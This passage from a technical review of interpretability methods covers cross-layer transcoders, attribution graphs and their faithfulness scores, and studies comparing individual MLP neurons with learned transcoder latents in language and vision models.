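Here z_s is the source's value, and w(s→t) is the sum over every route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder direction, directly along the residual stream or through the frozen attention heads. Suppose the source is at layer 3 and the target at layer 6. The source writes to the outputs of layers 3, 4 and 5 before the target reads the stream. If the dot products of those three vectors with the target's encoder direction are 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05, and no attention heads are involved, w is 0.4. With a source value of 2, the edge is 0.8.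 All the edges into a latent add up exactly to its value before the threshold.

The resulting attribution graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, active latents, error nodes, and the output tokens to which the model assigns high probability. Researchers can also build such graphs from neurons or pieces of the weights.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If Â is the matrix of rescaled edges, the total influence of one node on another along paths of any length is an entry of:

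B = Â + Â² + Â³ + …

Pruning keeps the nodes that together carry about 80 percent of the influence on the output, and then the edges that carry about 98 percent of what remains. This usually removes about nine nodes in ten. For another acronym prompt, it left 55 nodes, compared with 236 at a node threshold of 95 percent.

The researchers do the last step by hand. Three latents respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only its initial D matters for this prompt, so the researchers merge the three into one "supernode". In the finished graph, latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate latents that promote D, A and G in the right positions, and these promote "DAG".

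As with per-layer transcoders, freezing the attention patterns means the graph can't show why a head attended to a particular word. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph shows only that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues later developed a way to explain attention patterns by interactions between features and added the results to attribution graphs (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025).

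By default, the graph also leaves out inactive latents. In Haiku, latents for familiar people and facts can suppress the latents for being unable to answer. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher may need to know why the "unable to answer" latents were inactive.

### Why an exact match proves little

On the prompt it was built for, the local replacement model has exactly the same internal activations and outputs as the original, because the error nodes add back whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct.

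With error nodes added, even a useless CLT would match the original model exactly. If all its latents were permanently off, the error nodes would equal the full outputs of the MLP blocks. The graph would then consist only of tokens, error nodes and outputs, and would explain almost nothing.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away. The useful questions are how much of the computation the error nodes account for, and whether the local replacement model still agrees with the original model after a perturbation.

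### Two scores for a graph

The replacement score and the graph completeness score both measure how much of a graph's influence avoids the error nodes. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write out the definitions. With t as the output token and B as the influence matrix from the pruning step:

Replacement = Σ_e B(t, e)

Graph completeness = Σ_v B(t, v) f_v / Σ_v B(t, v)

In the first formula, e runs over the prompt's tokens. Every path traced back from the output ends at either a token or an error node, so the formula gives the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output through latents alone. In the second, v runs over the latents and the output, which has weight 1, and f_v is the share of v's input that does not come from error nodes.

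Suppose the output gets 60 percent of its input from one latent, 20 percent directly from a token and 20 percent from an error node. The latent gets half its input from tokens and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The graph completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5)/(1 + 0.6) = 0.69. The completeness score is higher because it counts the explained part of each node's input, whereas the replacement score counts only paths from tokens to the output that contain no error node.

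Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone":

| Substitute, 10 million latents | Graph completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These scores come from only two graphs. The average path lengths, 2.3 steps for the CLT and 3.7 for per-layer transcoders, come from the Copenhagen prompt, so combining them with the scores in the table gives only a rough guide. Averages over a larger set of prompts also favoured the CLT.

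Reconstruction errors compound at every step, so a substitute can raise its replacement score by using shorter paths, whether or not the original model uses them. Both scores are calculated inside the substitute, so a CLT with no reconstruction error would get a perfect 1 on both even if its steps were entirely different from the original's.

### Editing the original model

Ameisen and colleagues check a graph against the original model by changing the value of a latent, adding the corresponding change to the model's MLP outputs over a range of layers, and running the remaining layers. They keep the attention patterns frozen, as in the graph.

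For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku's graph had one pathway for the last digits and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the latents for a number ending in 6, the later latents for last digits weakened, but those for approximate size mostly did not. The model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the latents for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92. The graph therefore correctly showed separate pathways but was not accurate in every detail.

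Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each latent in turn and compared the effect on later latents with the influence that the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72. Some of this agreement is probably built into the test. They point out that with attention frozen, the direct effect of one latent on the next is nearly guaranteed to match the graph, so only the indirect effects further along really test it. In the case studies, they also edited whole groups of latents, often reversed them instead of switching them off, and chose the range of layers that had the largest effect.

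A broader check is to make the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compare the resulting changes downstream. One layer later, these had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so even ideal rescaling would leave 36 percent of the squared length of the change unmatched. The mismatch grew considerably over later layers. Larger CLTs reconstruct activations better, but they were slightly worse at matching the direction of the change and clearly worse at matching its size. Better reconstruction may therefore have somewhat reduced mechanistic fidelity in this test.

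I would not conclude from this that the graphs are wrong in outline.

Ameisen and colleagues say that their circuits may be accurate at a very coarse level. They found that predictions of effects a few layers downstream were reasonably good.

### Two steps collapsed into one

The Copenhagen prompt also shows how a CLT can hide a step. With per-layer transcoders, latents for Copenhagen activate a latent for Denmark, and the Copenhagen and Denmark latents then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT's graph doesn't show this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues note that if the original model works this way, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful, but nobody knows the model's true circuit.

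In the Boolean toy model mentioned earlier, the true circuit is known because the researchers set the weights by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR means that the two inputs differ. It has two MLP layers with a residual stream. The first layer computes four values:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

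If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1; otherwise both are 0. The same goes for c and d with g and h. The second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

| a, b, c, d | e + f | g + h | i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 latents at each layer. Under enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using eight latents at the first layer and none at the second. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and the other four detected cases where one of the XORs is false.

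A latent that computes a − b + c − d with a threshold of 3 is active only for the input (1, −1, 1, −1), because the sum equals 4 for that input and at most 2 for any other. Its first decoder can write e = 1 and g = 1 to the first layer's output, and its second decoder can write i = 1 to the second layer's output, so the CLT acts as a lookup table.

Erasing e, f, g and h before they reach the second layer makes i = 0 for every input in the original network. In the CLT, i stays at 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) because it doesn't depend on those values.

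Unfamiliar inputs can also expose it, as a reader of the study suggested. With a = 3 and the other three inputs unchanged, the original gives e = 3, g = 1 and i = 3. The example latent has a value of 6 instead of 4, so it would write i = 1.5.

Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network found the right circuit. The second transcoder could have read a, b, c and d, which are still in the residual stream, but it learned nonzero weights only for e, f, g and h.

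### Why the shortcut is cheap

The CLT's sparsity penalty favours the lookup table because the first-layer latents have to be active anyway to reconstruct e, f, g and h. Giving them a second decoder increases the penalty much less than activating another latent at the second layer.

The reason lies in how the penalty measures decoders. If a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, the joined vector has a length of √N, not N. The tanh then flattens the difference further. For latents with a value of 1 and c = 1, the penalties before multiplying by λ are:

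| Layers written to | One latent with many decoders | A separate latent at each layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.52 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 12.19 |

With a TopK rule, which limits only the number of active latents, the extra decoders cost nothing at all.

This lower sparsity penalty is deliberate because it lets one latent represent a feature that the model rewrites at every layer. But the loss also rewards a shortcut that skips ten layers of calculation, because it cannot distinguish that shortcut from a feature that persists through ten layers.

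A shallow substitute for a deep calculation usually needs many more latents, which limits how far this can go. As the researchers acknowledge, a lookup table that is easy to build for 16 inputs may be impossible to build for ordinary language. The toy model therefore shows that the incentive exists, but not how strong it is in a large model.

### Signs of collapse in language models

The same researchers looked for the effect in GPT-2 small by training a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders with matching settings. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. In the per-layer transcoders, the number stayed about the same across layers.

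For Gemma 2 2B, they used existing transcoders and measured how much each layer's latents contributed to the top prediction. Nearly all of this contribution came from the first two layers in the cross-layer transcoder's graphs, but it built up steadily with depth in the per-layer graphs. Different teams had trained the cross-layer and per-layer transcoders, so some of the gap could come from differences in training.

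Both patterns fit the theory, but a perfectly faithful CLT would also shift activity towards early layers if many features appear early and persist. The researchers call this evidence indirect, because there is no known circuit to compare it with.

Their most detailed case is the MIT software licence, which Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The per-layer graph contained one group of latents that promoted words about selling and another that promoted present-tense verbs. The second group also activated outside the licence, on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of such verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Pushing those latents below zero changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and a similar edit worked on a licence the researchers had made up.

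They found no counterpart to the verb latents in the CLT. The CLT's graph ran mostly from the first two layers directly to the output, which suggests pure memorisation. The per-layer graph instead suggests that ordinary grammar stays active and a memorised correction is added to it.

The edits are decent evidence that the model responds to the verb directions, and somewhat weaker evidence that it normally uses them to predict "sell". The researchers acknowledge that the CLT could be right and that the intermediate structure could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. A commenter objected that the example might show only that one CLT missed one middle-layer feature. The researchers replied that this was their point, since the loss encourages CLTs to miss such features, and that they were working on more cases.

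They also proposed remedies, such as adding up the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors separately for each layer, which would remove the √N discount, or letting each latent write only to the next few layers. Another commenter had briefly tried the first remedy on CLTs for Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how active latents were spread across layers, so either the discount is not the main cause of the imbalance or removing it is not enough.

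### Sharing one budget across layers

Zhuo and colleagues have made CLTs more accurate without addressing the incentive. An ordinary TopK rule gives every layer the same number of active latents, but some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others. In the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base, ten active latents per layer left more than 40 percent of the variance unexplained in some middle layers and less than 4 percent in the last.

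Cross-Layer TopK pools the latents from all the layers and keeps the 360 with the highest scores for each token. A latent's score is its value multiplied by the length of its joined decoder vector. Zhuo and colleagues compared this with three alternatives, each with 32,768 latents per layer, and scored the graphs on the same 100 prompts:

| Sparsity rule | Active latents per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Graph completeness |
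|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 0.322 | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 0.276 | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 0.290 | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 0.271 | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Cross-Layer TopK performed best, though its lead over the ordinary TopK rule is small. JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active latents. However, 41 percent of its latents were dead, so a better-tuned version might perform considerably better.

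The method gave about 14 latents per token to layers 3 and 16, but only 0.9 to the last layer. Zhuo and colleagues say early layers get more because their latents can write to later layers with little penalty, which is the same incentive that led to the toy model's shortcut. Their tests measure reconstruction, graph scores and training speed, which cannot show whether the early latents skip steps in the original model's computation.

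### Open tools

Most CLT research began at Anthropic, but other groups can now repeat it. Anthropic released a library for computing attribution graphs in 2025, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, reports that several groups have re-implemented the method. The library's first release used per-layer transcoders, which take less compute to train than CLTs.

Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) added an open library, *CLT-Forge*, for training the CLTs themselves. They trained a CLT with about a million latents for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on one machine with eight H100s. For Llama-3.2-1B and GPT-2, they report replacement scores of about 0.8 and graph completeness of about 0.95. These are higher than the scores for Qwen3-8B-Base, but the models and prompts differ, so the comparison does not show which CLT is better.

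Draye and colleagues also tried training a CLT to maximise the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy. The score may be a poor training objective anyway, because shortcuts can raise it.

### Replacing layers in a vision model

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, ran the full replacement test on image classifiers, without error nodes. They used CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions. It splits the image into patches and adds a class token, whose final vector represents the whole image. The version in the table has 12 layers, and the figures are percentages of images classified correctly:

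| MLP blocks replaced | CIFAR-100 | COCO | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65 | 43.12 | 80.42 |
| Last five layers, CLT | 62.08 | 43.10 | 80.44 |
| All layers, CLT | 51.12 | 39.12 | 68.90 |
| All layers, per-layer transcoders | 53.89 | 39.54 | 70.10 |
| All layers, class token only, CLT | 61.74 | 43.36 | 80.86 |

Replacing the last five layers with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had almost no effect on accuracy, but replacing every layer lowered it by 4 to 11.5 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, the CLT explained an average of about 91 percent of the variance per layer, so the loss of accuracy came from errors that looked small in individual layers. Per-layer transcoders did slightly better than the CLT when every layer was replaced.

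The result for the class token is less impressive than it looks because most of the original calculation remained. The patches still went through the original MLP blocks, and the class token could collect their information through attention. Accuracy is also a lenient measure of fidelity because improvements can offset damage, as they can with loss.

Chatzoudis and colleagues then used the CLT to work out which layers matter most to the final one, by splitting its reconstruction of the last MLP output into contributions from each earlier layer. On ImageNet-100, removing the largest contribution lowered accuracy from 80.54 to 74.94 percent, while keeping only the four largest left it at 80.56. This is good evidence that the scores identify the important contributions to the CLT's reconstruction. But a large contribution from an early layer could mean either that the original model completed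 the relevant computation there or that the CLT bypassed the layers in between, and removing the contribution has the same effect in both cases.

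## Individual neurons as the units of explanation

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and cross-layer transcoders are learned approximations, so a description of their latents may be false of the network. Neurons avoid this problem because they are part of the network. Researchers moved away from them because most neurons in language models seemed to serve several unrelated functions, and circuits built from them looked too large to understand. Work since 2025 suggests that these apparent problems came partly from where researchers measured neurons and how they chose them.

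### The case against neurons

Marks and colleagues provided some of the strongest evidence against using neurons as the units of explanation. On the subject-verb agreement benchmark, fewer than 100 SAE latents and error nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Removing a few nodes from the SAE circuits destroyed the model's performance, whereas it took the removal of hundreds of neurons to do the same. Crowdworkers also rated the latents much easier to interpret than the neurons.

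The comparison had two weaknesses. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that counting each error node as one unit favors the SAE circuits, because the node contains a whole vector of unexplained activity. They also used "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation vector, whether or not a nonlinearity came before it. Their neuron circuits therefore included coordinates of the residual stream and of attention and MLP outputs, where the choice of axes is mostly arbitrary.

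### Measuring before the output projection

Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with neurons in the stricter sense, meaning the MLP's activations before the matrix W₂ projects them back into the residual stream. Circuits made of these neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates.

A reduction of this size is plausible because W₂ spreads each neuron's activation over the whole output. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single active neuron changes up to 4,096 output coordinates, so a mechanism that needs one neuron can appear to need thousands of them. Arora and colleagues also found that a few neurons had unusually large effects, so a small set of neurons accounted for more of the behaviour. The most important neurons came from many layers, while the most important output coordinates were nearly all in the last two layers.

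The pattern was similar in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In Llama, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits, but a better way of choosing the neurons eliminated this difference.

### Choosing neurons with RelP

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 at every token position. Ablating them one at a time would require a separate run for each, so researchers estimate all the effects together from derivatives:

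Score = (v − v′) × ∂m/∂v

Here v is the neuron's value on the original prompt, v′ is its value on the counterfactual prompt, and m is the logit difference between the two verb forms. If a neuron's values are 5 and 3, and m rises by 0.2 for each unit of the neuron, its score is 0.4. This estimate, called attribution patching, is exact only if m changes linearly between the two values. Integrated gradients improves on it by averaging the derivative at several points between those values, 10 in these experiments, but needs a backward pass through the model for each point.

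RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. It computes the derivative in a simplified version of the model whose nonlinear steps are partly frozen at their values for the current prompt. Llama's MLP blocks are gated, which means that each neuron multiplies two readings of the block's input, g and u:

a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g × sigmoid(g)

The sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with g. Arora and colleagues use four rules:

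| Operation | Rule for the derivative |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Hold the divisor fixed |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights fixed |
| SiLU | Hold sigmoid(g) fixed |
| Multiplication of SiLU(g) by u | Halve the derivative |

The last rule halves the scores for g and u to prevent double counting. If g = 3 and u = 2, the sigmoid is about 0.95 and the neuron's value is about 5.7. Multiplying each reading by its derivative gives 5.7 for g and another 5.7 for u, a total of 11.4. Halving both brings the total back to 5.7. Without this rule, a path's score would double at each MLP block the path passes through.

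Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared the scores from RelP and attribution patching with the effects of actually replacing activations, using 100 pairs of prompts about who received an object. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. In SAE circuits for Pythia-70M, RelP was about as faithful as integrated gradients, and its main benefit was speed.

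### A small circuit with many connections

Using RelP, Arora and colleagues found a circuit of about 200 neurons with nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement benchmark. It was about as compact as the SAE circuits, even though those could include error nodes. They used RelP only to select the neurons and ran the final tests on the original model. Neurons also did well when the researchers chose them without counterfactual prompts.

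This result overturns the old comparison on the same benchmark, but that benchmark covers only four sentence templates. A list of 200 neurons also does not explain how they work together. When Arora and colleagues tested connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 percent faithfulness, far too many for a person to read.

Researchers can get a readable circuit by explaining only part of a mechanism. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a subject-verb agreement circuit in Pythia-1B with 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject process its number, the head carries this information to the position where the model predicts the verb, and eight neurons there affect the choice of verb form, though some of them seem to oppose the correct form. The paper describes this circuit as one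 route and not the complete mechanism, because another head and neurons at the preposition also carry information about number.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require two facts, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, RelP selected 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They then picked 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Earlier work with cross-layer transcoders had found the same categories in a different model.

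To test the groups, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way, but the "state" group did not change it. Suppressing "Texas", for example, made the model name the capital of another state. The researchers chose one multiplier per group to display, so the test shows what these neurons can do more clearly than how much the model normally relies on them.

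A test across all 50 questions in the dataset is more convincing. Scaling one "say a capital" neuron between zero and twice its normal value could change the top answer from the capital to the state for most questions. This suggests that the model first works out the state, then converts it to the capital in a separate step.

The team left out 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many positions, because they judged that these neurons carried no useful information about the task. Omitting them is reasonable for drawing a readable diagram, but the model may still need them to answer correctly.

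### Simple baselines from existing neurons

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, tested neurons on benchmarks designed for SAEs. They used either every neuron in a layer or only the 10 most active for each token. These are some of their results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| Units | Variance explained | Absorption (lower is better) | Concept detection |
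|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.70 | 0.087 | 0.846 |
| Transcoder latents | 0.64 | 0.025 | 0.854 |
| All neurons | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.827 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.16 | 0.000 | 0.768 |
| All neurons, random model | 1.00 | 0.007 | 0.798 |

The full set of neurons explains all the variance because it is the original layer. It scores about as well as the learned latents, or better, on the other two measures. But a random model also does well on both, so these scores are weak evidence that any of the units are the right ones. The ten most active neurons explain only 16 percent of the variance, so they are a poor substitute for the layer.

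Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, built a better substitute from neurons. They first treated the positive and negative values of each neuron as two separate units. In a gated block, a neuron with g = 3 has a value of about 5.7 when u = 2 and −5.7 when u = −2. If g and u are the dot products of the input with w_gate and w_up, large positive values occur mainly when the input points along w_gate + w_up, and large negative values when it points along w_gate − w_up. These two directions are nearly perpendicular, so one neuron can respond strongly to two different kinds of input. Some apparent polysemanticity may come from grouping the positive and negative values into one unit.

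They then kept only the k largest units for each token, with k usually between 32 and 128. On Gemma 3 4B, the KL divergence from the original model was high, and the fraction of variance unexplained was above 1, so the pruned output was a worse reconstruction than a constant average. The likely cause is a normalisation step that Gemma 3 applies after each MLP block.

To correct this, they trained one linear map for each layer. If y is the pruned output, the corrected output is:

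ŷ = W_recon y + b

With the correction, KL divergence fell below that of transcoders, but reconstruction error was still much higher. Adding a direct linear path from the block's input improved reconstruction but not KL divergence. The same pattern appeared in other models. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to matter little for the model's output, as Braun and colleagues had found for SAEs.

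The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear map partly to reduce KL divergence, while transcoders are normally trained only for reconstruction. Each map for Gemma 3 4B also has 2,560 × 2,560 weights, or about 6.6 million. This is small compared with a wide transcoder, but the map changes the direction that every neuron writes, so the corrected model is also a learned substitute.

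### Latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski noticed that many transcoder latents closely resembled individual neurons. They call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both match those of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7. In a space with thousands of dimensions, matches this close almost never happen by chance.

They examined 13 openly available transcoders. In the Gemma 3 models, at a layer two-thirds of the way through and with a threshold of 0.6, neuron features made up a minority of the dictionary but most of the activations:

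| Gemma 3 model | Share of latents | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Neuron features account for so many activations because they are active more than ten times as often as other latents, on average. Their share of the dictionary rises with model size mainly because larger models have more neurons, while these transcoders all have 262,000 latents. A small minority of latents can copy neurons and still account for most activations, which helps explain why Ye and colleagues found that most transcoder latents had no close counterpart in the original layer.

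In Gemma 3 4B, with the stricter threshold of 0.7, the share of active latents that were neuron features rose from 22 percent in the first half of the layers to 53 percent in the second half, but in Qwen 3 1.7B it fell from 26 to 14 percent.

### Latents that match no neuron

The remaining latents could represent real features spread over many neurons, or they could be arbitrary directions that help with reconstruction. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for evidence by comparing Jacobians, the matrices that describe how a block's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. Their alignment score is the cosine similarity between the two matrices, flattened into vectors.

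In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder had an alignment of about 0.3 with the original block. Neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, while all the other latents together scored about 0.05. In late layers, the same number of real neurons, without the trained linear map, matched the block at least as well as the full transcoder.

This is good evidence that neuron features account for most of the transcoder's match to the block's local responses. But the measure suits neurons, because the block's Jacobian is a sum of one simple matrix per neuron. Suppose ten neurons with perpendicular reading directions and perpendicular writing directions always act together to represent one feature. A single latent that reads and writes their average directions could reproduce their joint output exactly, but its Jacobian alignment would be only 1/√10, or about 0.32. The missing alignment comes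 from inputs that would activate the ten neurons separately, which by assumption never occur. A latent with a low score is therefore suspect but not necessarily meaningless.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders from different random starting points. They counted a latent as stable if the other run contained one with similar encoder and decoder directions, using a threshold of 0.7 for both. These are the results for TopK transcoders with 64 active latents:

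| Latents in dictionary | Stable latents | Stable share of dictionary | Stable latents that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 48% |

Increasing the dictionary from 256,000 latents to a million added only about 1,600 stable ones. The original layer has 20,480 units, counting each neuron's positive and negative values separately, so the widest dictionary had only slightly more stable latents than the layer has units.

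JumpReLU transcoders gave a different result. One with 262,000 latents had about 67,000 stable latents but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least 54,000 of the stable latents did not match a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these latents, and their claim in the abstract that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP seems too strong for this type of transcoder.

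Part of the instability in TopK transcoders may come from incomplete training. Latents that matched no neuron often stayed near their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to those directions. Starting the encoder directions at neurons instead raised the share of latents with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to a neuron from 11 to 92 percent, and training reached the same loss faster. Because the starting point can produce much of the alignment with neurons, alignment is better evidence when training starts from random directions.

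Another experiment shows that a replacement can reproduce most of a block's output while recovering few of its neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained gated MLP blocks to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B, using the same architecture but different numbers of neurons. A block of the original width recovered 72.6 percent of the neurons. A block one-eighth as wide recovered only 0.9 percent but still explained about 85 percent of the variance in the output.

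### Arithmetic and line breaks

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle, which suggests that it might count around a cycle of 12. It adds using features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal addition. A feature with a period of 10, for example, responds similarly to 14 and 24.

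Feucht and colleagues traced addition to 28 neurons in one MLP block. Shabalin and Piotrowski then looked for transcoder latents that write to the same part of the residual stream. In an openly available transcoder with about 131,000 latents, 87 qualified. Of these, 63 closely matched a neuron's output direction, while the other 24 had weaker matches. The researchers subtracted the latents' contributions from the original block's output and measured the model's accuracy on addition:

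| Removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 latents | 30.6% |
| The 63 closely matched latents | 75.2% |
| The other 24 latents | No noticeable change |

The results support the claim that the transcoder and the neurons describe much of the same mechanism. But the 63 closely matched latents do not account for the whole fall to 30.6 percent, since removing only them leaves accuracy at 75.2 percent. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that the other 24 are artifacts of incomplete training because removing them has no visible effect. Yet removing them along with the 63 lowers accuracy by a further 44.6 percentage points. The two groups may write overlapping information, so that removing the 24 affects accuracy only when the 63 are also missing.

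Their other case study concerns line breaks. In 2025 Gurnee and others found latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku that activate at particular character positions within a line and help the model predict when the line will end. To look for similar latents in Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski gave the model passages from *Pride and Prejudice* broken into lines of fixed width. Of the eight clearest position latents in layer 20, seven closely followed the activity of a single neuron.

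A wider search across all 34 layers found 142 latents that passed an automatic test for responding to a particular position, but only 27 of them were neuron features. The researchers think the test was too loose, so many of the 142 may not count characters at all. The eight clear examples show that neurons can explain some of these latents, but not how common such cases are.

### What transcoders find that neurons miss

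Single neurons detect many ordinary concepts at least as well as single transcoder latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two on 113 classification tasks using AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. On Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron averaged 0.877 and the best single latent averaged 0.849.

Transcoders did better than neurons on specific pairs of words, such as "social security". For each of 1,500 pairs, the researchers selected the best single detector from the first six layers and looked at the text that activated it most strongly. This text contained the right pair in 75.6 percent of cases for Gemma 3 4B's transcoders and in almost none for neurons. A detector that combined eight neurons could still reach an AUC of 0.99, so a classifier can recognise a concept very well from units that are not dedicated to it.

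The transcoder's advantage also depended on how it was trained. For Qwen 3 4B, a Matryoshka transcoder found the right pair in 21.7 percent of cases, compared with 2.6 percent for an ordinary TopK transcoder. Each of these word pairs is rare, so it can more easily have its own unit in a dictionary with hundreds of thousands of latents than in a layer with about 10,000 neurons.

Neurons are also harder to interpret at lower activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten excerpts for each of two units, then asked which unit a new excerpt belonged to. The model was about as accurate for neurons as for transcoder latents when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably less accurate for neurons when they came from the full range. A label that fits a neuron's top examples can therefore fail to describe much of its normal activity.

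Gemma 3 4B completes the prompt "Translation of the word 'красное'" with "red". Three neurons in layer 22 respond to the Russian word, but none is specific to red. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding fragments such as "ted". A TopK transcoder has latents that respond only to "red" in their strongest examples. The decoder direction of one of these latents has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons. This is preliminary evidence that transcoders can sometimes separate the functions of polysemantic neurons, but it is unclear whether the model itself uses the cleaner features.

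Supplementing neurons with transcoder features may matter most in early layers. In attribution graphs for nine transcoders, neuron features made up at most about a third of the nodes in the first third of the layers. In the last third, they made up at least 40 percent for all but one or two transcoders. Neuron-based graphs for Gemma 3 4B also had lower replacement scores than graphs from the best transcoders with the same number of active units. A neuron graph can always reach a perfect score by including every neuron, but then it is no simpler than the original MLP blocks.

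### What real neurons guarantee

Splitting an MLP block into its neurons is exact, so a description that includes every neuron needs no error node. The model itself uses each neuron's weights, and they don't depend on the random seed of a separate dictionary. Researchers can also edit these weights directly to change the model.

Shabalin and Piotrowski edited individual neurons in Gemma 3 27B, which often produces distressed-sounding replies when a user repeatedly rejects its answers to impossible puzzles. They used attribution and a language model's judgements to select 41 neurons, then multiplied the neurons' output weights by −4. The average distress rating fell from 5.1 to 3.9 out of 10, while scores on two general benchmarks did not change. These neurons can therefore influence the behaviour, but reversing and amplifying their outputs is a much stronger change than removing them.

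These guarantees do not cover an explanation that uses only some of the neurons. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the correct verb's lead, ten others each subtract 0.6, and ablating a neuron reduces its contribution to zero. The full model's lead is 10 − 6 = 4. A circuit of four neurons that each add 1 also gives 4, so its faithfulness is a perfect 1. The neurons outside it contribute 6 − 6 = 0, so its completeness is a perfect 0. The circuit passes both tests while leaving out 16 of the 20 neurons that affect the answer.

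Real models also contain opposing neurons, for example in the agreement circuit in Pythia-1B. Testing other combinations of ablations would expose the problem in this example, but the usual circuit scores would not. Pruning can similarly leave a circuit that does the task differently from the full model, even though all its parts came from that model.

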